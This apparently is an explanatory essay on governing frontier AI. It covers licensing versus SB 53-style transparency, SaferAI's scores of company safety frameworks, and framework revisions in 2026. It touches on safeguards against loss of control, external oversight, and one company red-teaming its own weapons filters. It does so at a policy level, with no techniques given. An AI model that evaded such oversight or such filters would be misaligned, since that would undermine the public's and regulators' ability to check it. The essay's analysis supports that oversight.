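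Resident examiners could catch problems that outsiders learn about months later, such as a test with a misconfigured internet connection. They might also come to see things as the company does. The NRC limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. AI examiners would also be tempted by the far higher salaries that the companies they inspect could offer.

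*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is vague about what happens if an examiner finds that safeguards are inadequate. It includes penalties for companies that conceal serious risks, but mainly in connection with military and intelligence uses. It doesn't describe a licence that the government could refuse.

### Voluntary promises and federal bills

The White House has relied on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had completed the framework in August but had not published it. Later that month, technology executives at the White House agreed to an accord that promised internal controls, dedicated internal oversight, independent external audits and board supervision. These measures overlap considerably with the six functions. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Steinbock (2026),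 in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement.

US senators have discussed a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the September draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

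In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, proposed six principles for federal law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a response to catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. They include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

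One of the main disputes is whether a federal law should replace the state laws. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that it must, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The three state laws are fairly similar, so a company could reduce the confusion by following the strictest rule on each point, but every new state law may add another deadline or definition. Replacing the state laws makes sense if the federal law is at least as strong, but a weaker one would remove the only binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers.

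### The case against licensing

Licensing can take years. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small nuclear reactor at the end of 2016, and the NRC's certification became final in January 2023. A review that took a tenth as long would still last about seven months, while Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about two months after publishing the system card for version 5.1.

A regulator could be much faster than that. The AI Security Institute already tests some models before their release, and a regulator could check small updates less thoroughly than new models. But speed also depends on knowing what to look for. Aviation regulators check designs against standards that engineers have refined over decades, while an AI regulator would have to decide on licences using tests that experts still dispute. It could approve a dangerous model and give the public false confidence,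 or needlessly hold back a useful one.

Expertise is the second problem. The companies know the most about their models and can pay experts more than governments can. A regulator without its own experts would have to rely on the companies' analysis, as the FAA did with Boeing. This is an argument for giving a regulator money and staff, but building a competent regulator takes years.

The third objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition. Suppose a licence costs $50 million in tests and paperwork. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $500 million. It is reasonable to be suspicious when large companies ask for regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), for example, calls for compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released.

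Governments can reduce this burden by exempting smaller companies. California's main duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a new company with rich investors could train a very capable model before selling anything. A threshold based on what a model can do would be better targeted, though someone would have to test the model first.

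### Trust but verify

California's approach is a compromise between licensing and leaving companies alone. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the reasoning. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and government bodies check what the companies claim. (Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one of the writers to Anthropic and an adviser to OpenAI.)

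This suits a field where nobody knows the right rules yet. A law that made a set of hacking puzzles the official test in 2025 would already be out of date. Incident reports could also give regulators some of the data that risk models lack, much as records of pump failures helped nuclear engineers.

So far, though, accountability rests more on trust than on verification. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, and the Illinois audits don't start until 2028. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also expect new difficulties if AI starts doing AI research without people. A law that collects evidence for later rules works best if lawmakers have time to write those rules.

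Under a licensing system, a company that can't show its model is safe has to wait, whereas under SB 53 it can disclose its assessment and release the model. Waiting is the better default if a mistake could kill thousands of people, but it needlessly delays the many models that would have done no serious harm.

Some companies now support a position in between. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for common transparency rules and for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Microsoft would make government testing compulsory only for models that advance the frontier. Governments could then demand more information or safeguards, set conditions on a model's use and, in serious cases, restrict a developer's access to computing power. Most developers would not need a licence, but officials would need to identify frontier models before release and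 have the legal authority to act before an emergency.

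## Do AI companies follow established risk management?

Judging by their published promises, AI companies follow only a small part of established risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

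The researchers turned the framework of Campos and colleagues into 65 criteria, such as whether a company names an owner for each risk. A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 100% if nothing is missing. "We will" earns more than "we may consider". The researchers weight the criteria by importance and group them into four dimensions, which count equally. Anthropic's overall score is therefore:

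(26% + 21% + 41% + 49%) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

| Dimension | Lowest | Median | Highest | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

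The last column is based on the best score any company achieved on each criterion. For example, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail, and only G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had set up a formal risk committee of managers. A company that copied both of these and every other best practice among the 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median.

This suggests that most companies could promise a lot more than they do. But some of the best promises may have been easy to make, because a company with less capable models may never have to act on what it wrote. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers.

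### The weakest areas

Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% for searching for unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. NVIDIA, for instance, said only that it might test for "emerging risks". OpenAI used to do better. In an early version of its framework, it promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

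Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance, with only 22%, for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from AI-driven fraud. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't specify how unlikely such harm must be. No company stated a limit that combined severity with probability or described a process for choosing one.

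Safeguards against loss of control had a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for listing how a safe model should behave, though it gave no measurable threshold. Anthropic promised to develop a positive case for safety but gave no plan.

The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and no other company scored above 25%.

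Companies did much better at describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for this. However, a clear procedure does not necessarily constrain executives. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90%. It has an advisory group that reviews the risks of its models, but its leaders can make decisions without the group's participation.

### How a revision can lower a score

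Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025, while the study was under way. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and lowered several of the company's scores:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | Lists what to monitor, including attempts at misuse and results of continued testing | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" |
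| Safety cases | The company "will" update them | The company "may" update them if it considers this necessary |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Gives doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a substantial acceleration | Refers to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Competitors | No provision | Lets the company cite its added risk compared with competitors to justify a release |
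| Who decides | Names three councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

If AI made research three times as fast as in 2020–2024, anyone could say that Google DeepMind had reached its threshold under version 2.0. The company could dispute this under version 3.0 by arguing about which historical rate to use and what counts as substantial.

Google DeepMind didn't explain the changes in this revision, so outsiders can't tell whether it became less careful. It may instead have found that its old thresholds were badly chosen, or simplified the document while keeping the same internal practices.

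### What the scores can't show

The study scores companies' written frameworks, which companies don't always follow. For example, xAI promised to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company could also be more careful than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues accept both possibilities, but argue that companies should publish the practices the study scored, because outsiders can't check unpublished promises.

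The study also scored whether a practice was present, not how good it was. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Similarly, Anthropic got by far the best score for a risk executive, although its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train and release models. Campos and colleagues want the chief risk officer to challenge such decisions without owning the risks, and the study notes this ambiguity.

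Scoring also involves judgement, and two reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. The researchers checked one another's scores and published their reasons for all 780, so a company that thinks a score is unfair can point to the exact sentence it disputes.

A more serious problem is that SaferAI also wrote the benchmark. Campos, Papadatos and Murray worked on both papers, so a low score partly means a company manages risk differently from how SaferAI would. Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark "aspirational" and say many criteria match practices with broad support among experts. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The study discloses this, but it is still a good reason to want ratings from another organization.

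### Other ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts gave the grades, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. Unlike SaferAI, they also considered factors outside the frameworks, such as safety research and current harms.

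| Company | SaferAI, framework | Future of Life Institute, framework | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two ratings agree on who leads but disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta, mainly because SaferAI rewards explicit promises. Meta was more specific about how its models could cause harm and how it would monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind used more phrases like "if deemed necessary".

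The Future of Life Institute's B- isn't comparable with the 34%, because its experts chose their own weights and had no fixed list of practices that would earn full marks. The same experts gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

According to Stelling and colleagues, METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, surveyed the elements that companies' frameworks have in common without scoring them. This avoids arguments about weights and benchmarks, but it can show only that a practice is common, not whether it is adequate.

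### Revisions in 2026

SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. In the old version, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In the new one, it separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has dropped the general promise to pause. It now lists security against leading state hacking groups among its recommendations for the industry. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

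Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. The person who led the rewrite adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. These points are reasonable, but a promise that lapses when competitors are careless protects least when competition is most dangerous. Anthropic did keep a narrower promise. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

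Anthropic also added some commitments:

- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its assessment of the overall risk and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify it.
- If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.
- Outside reviewers of these reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

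All 12 companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings, so the last change should raise Anthropic's score. Losing the promise to pause should lower it, since Anthropic had scored 50% for that promise. Its old score is therefore out of date, but it isn't clear whether a new one would be higher or lower.

The outside review is also not guaranteed. Anthropic must arrange one only if the trust asks for it, or if a report is both heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The company announced in November that it had met this threshold, but it based that decision partly on future models, so it could still argue that no model covered by its next report requires a review.

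Anthropic also added a public list of safety goals, which it says are not firm commitments. One goal was to find ways past its own filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after building an automated system and comparing its results with the outsiders' on the biological weapons filters. The target is useful and specific, but Anthropic both set it and judged its own success.

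OpenAI's practice changed faster than its framework. In September 2026, OpenAI was still classifying Astra under the Preparedness Framework it had updated in April 2025, although it had announced a rewrite in August. At the end of September, it was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards. SaferAI had given OpenAI 10% for describing how secure its models must be. OpenAI has since tightened its containment a great deal, but a score based only on the framework would not reflect this until OpenAI adds it to the framework.

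A company's practice can also get worse while its framework, and therefore the framework's score, stays the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, though the version SaferAI scored already covered the first two. The institute also found it unclear which body at the company could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and recommended a risk executive and independent audits. SaferAI's score of 12% for governance therefore still seemed about right in mid-2026.

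The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Since then, two of the four have paused anyway. OpenAI stopped some training in August and September. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause but no longer requires one in most circumstances. It is good that the company was more cautious than it had promised in writing, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

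### Three causes of the gap

In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management by cause, because each cause needs a different response.

A **lack of scientific consensus** seems to hold back safeguards against loss of control. Researchers haven't agreed on how to show that a capable model won't try to cause harm, so a company can't simply follow a standard. The median of 6% would probably stay low even if every company tried hard, so raising it will take research.

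Capability thresholds are one way AI companies' practice conflicts with established safety standards, which define risk by likelihood and severity. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability threshold leaves out factors such as who is trying to attack whom, so it is hard to justify a particular safeguard by pointing to a particular harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend using a risk limit to set the threshold, which would help connect it to likelihood and severity.

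Some risk management failures occur because organisations don't apply what people already agree on. For example, most don't list foreseeable misuses, though published lists and methods already exist to help them. Pressure from regulators, customers or insurers could help fix such failures without any scientific breakthrough.

SaferAI's scores give a rough idea of where each cause matters most. A company that combined the best governance practices of all the rated companies would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For risk analysis, the same approach would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that suitable methods may not exist yet.

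That can't be the whole explanation for risk analysis. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on its filters, so companies can measure this. They could commit to a figure now, even without proof that it would keep the risk below a limit.
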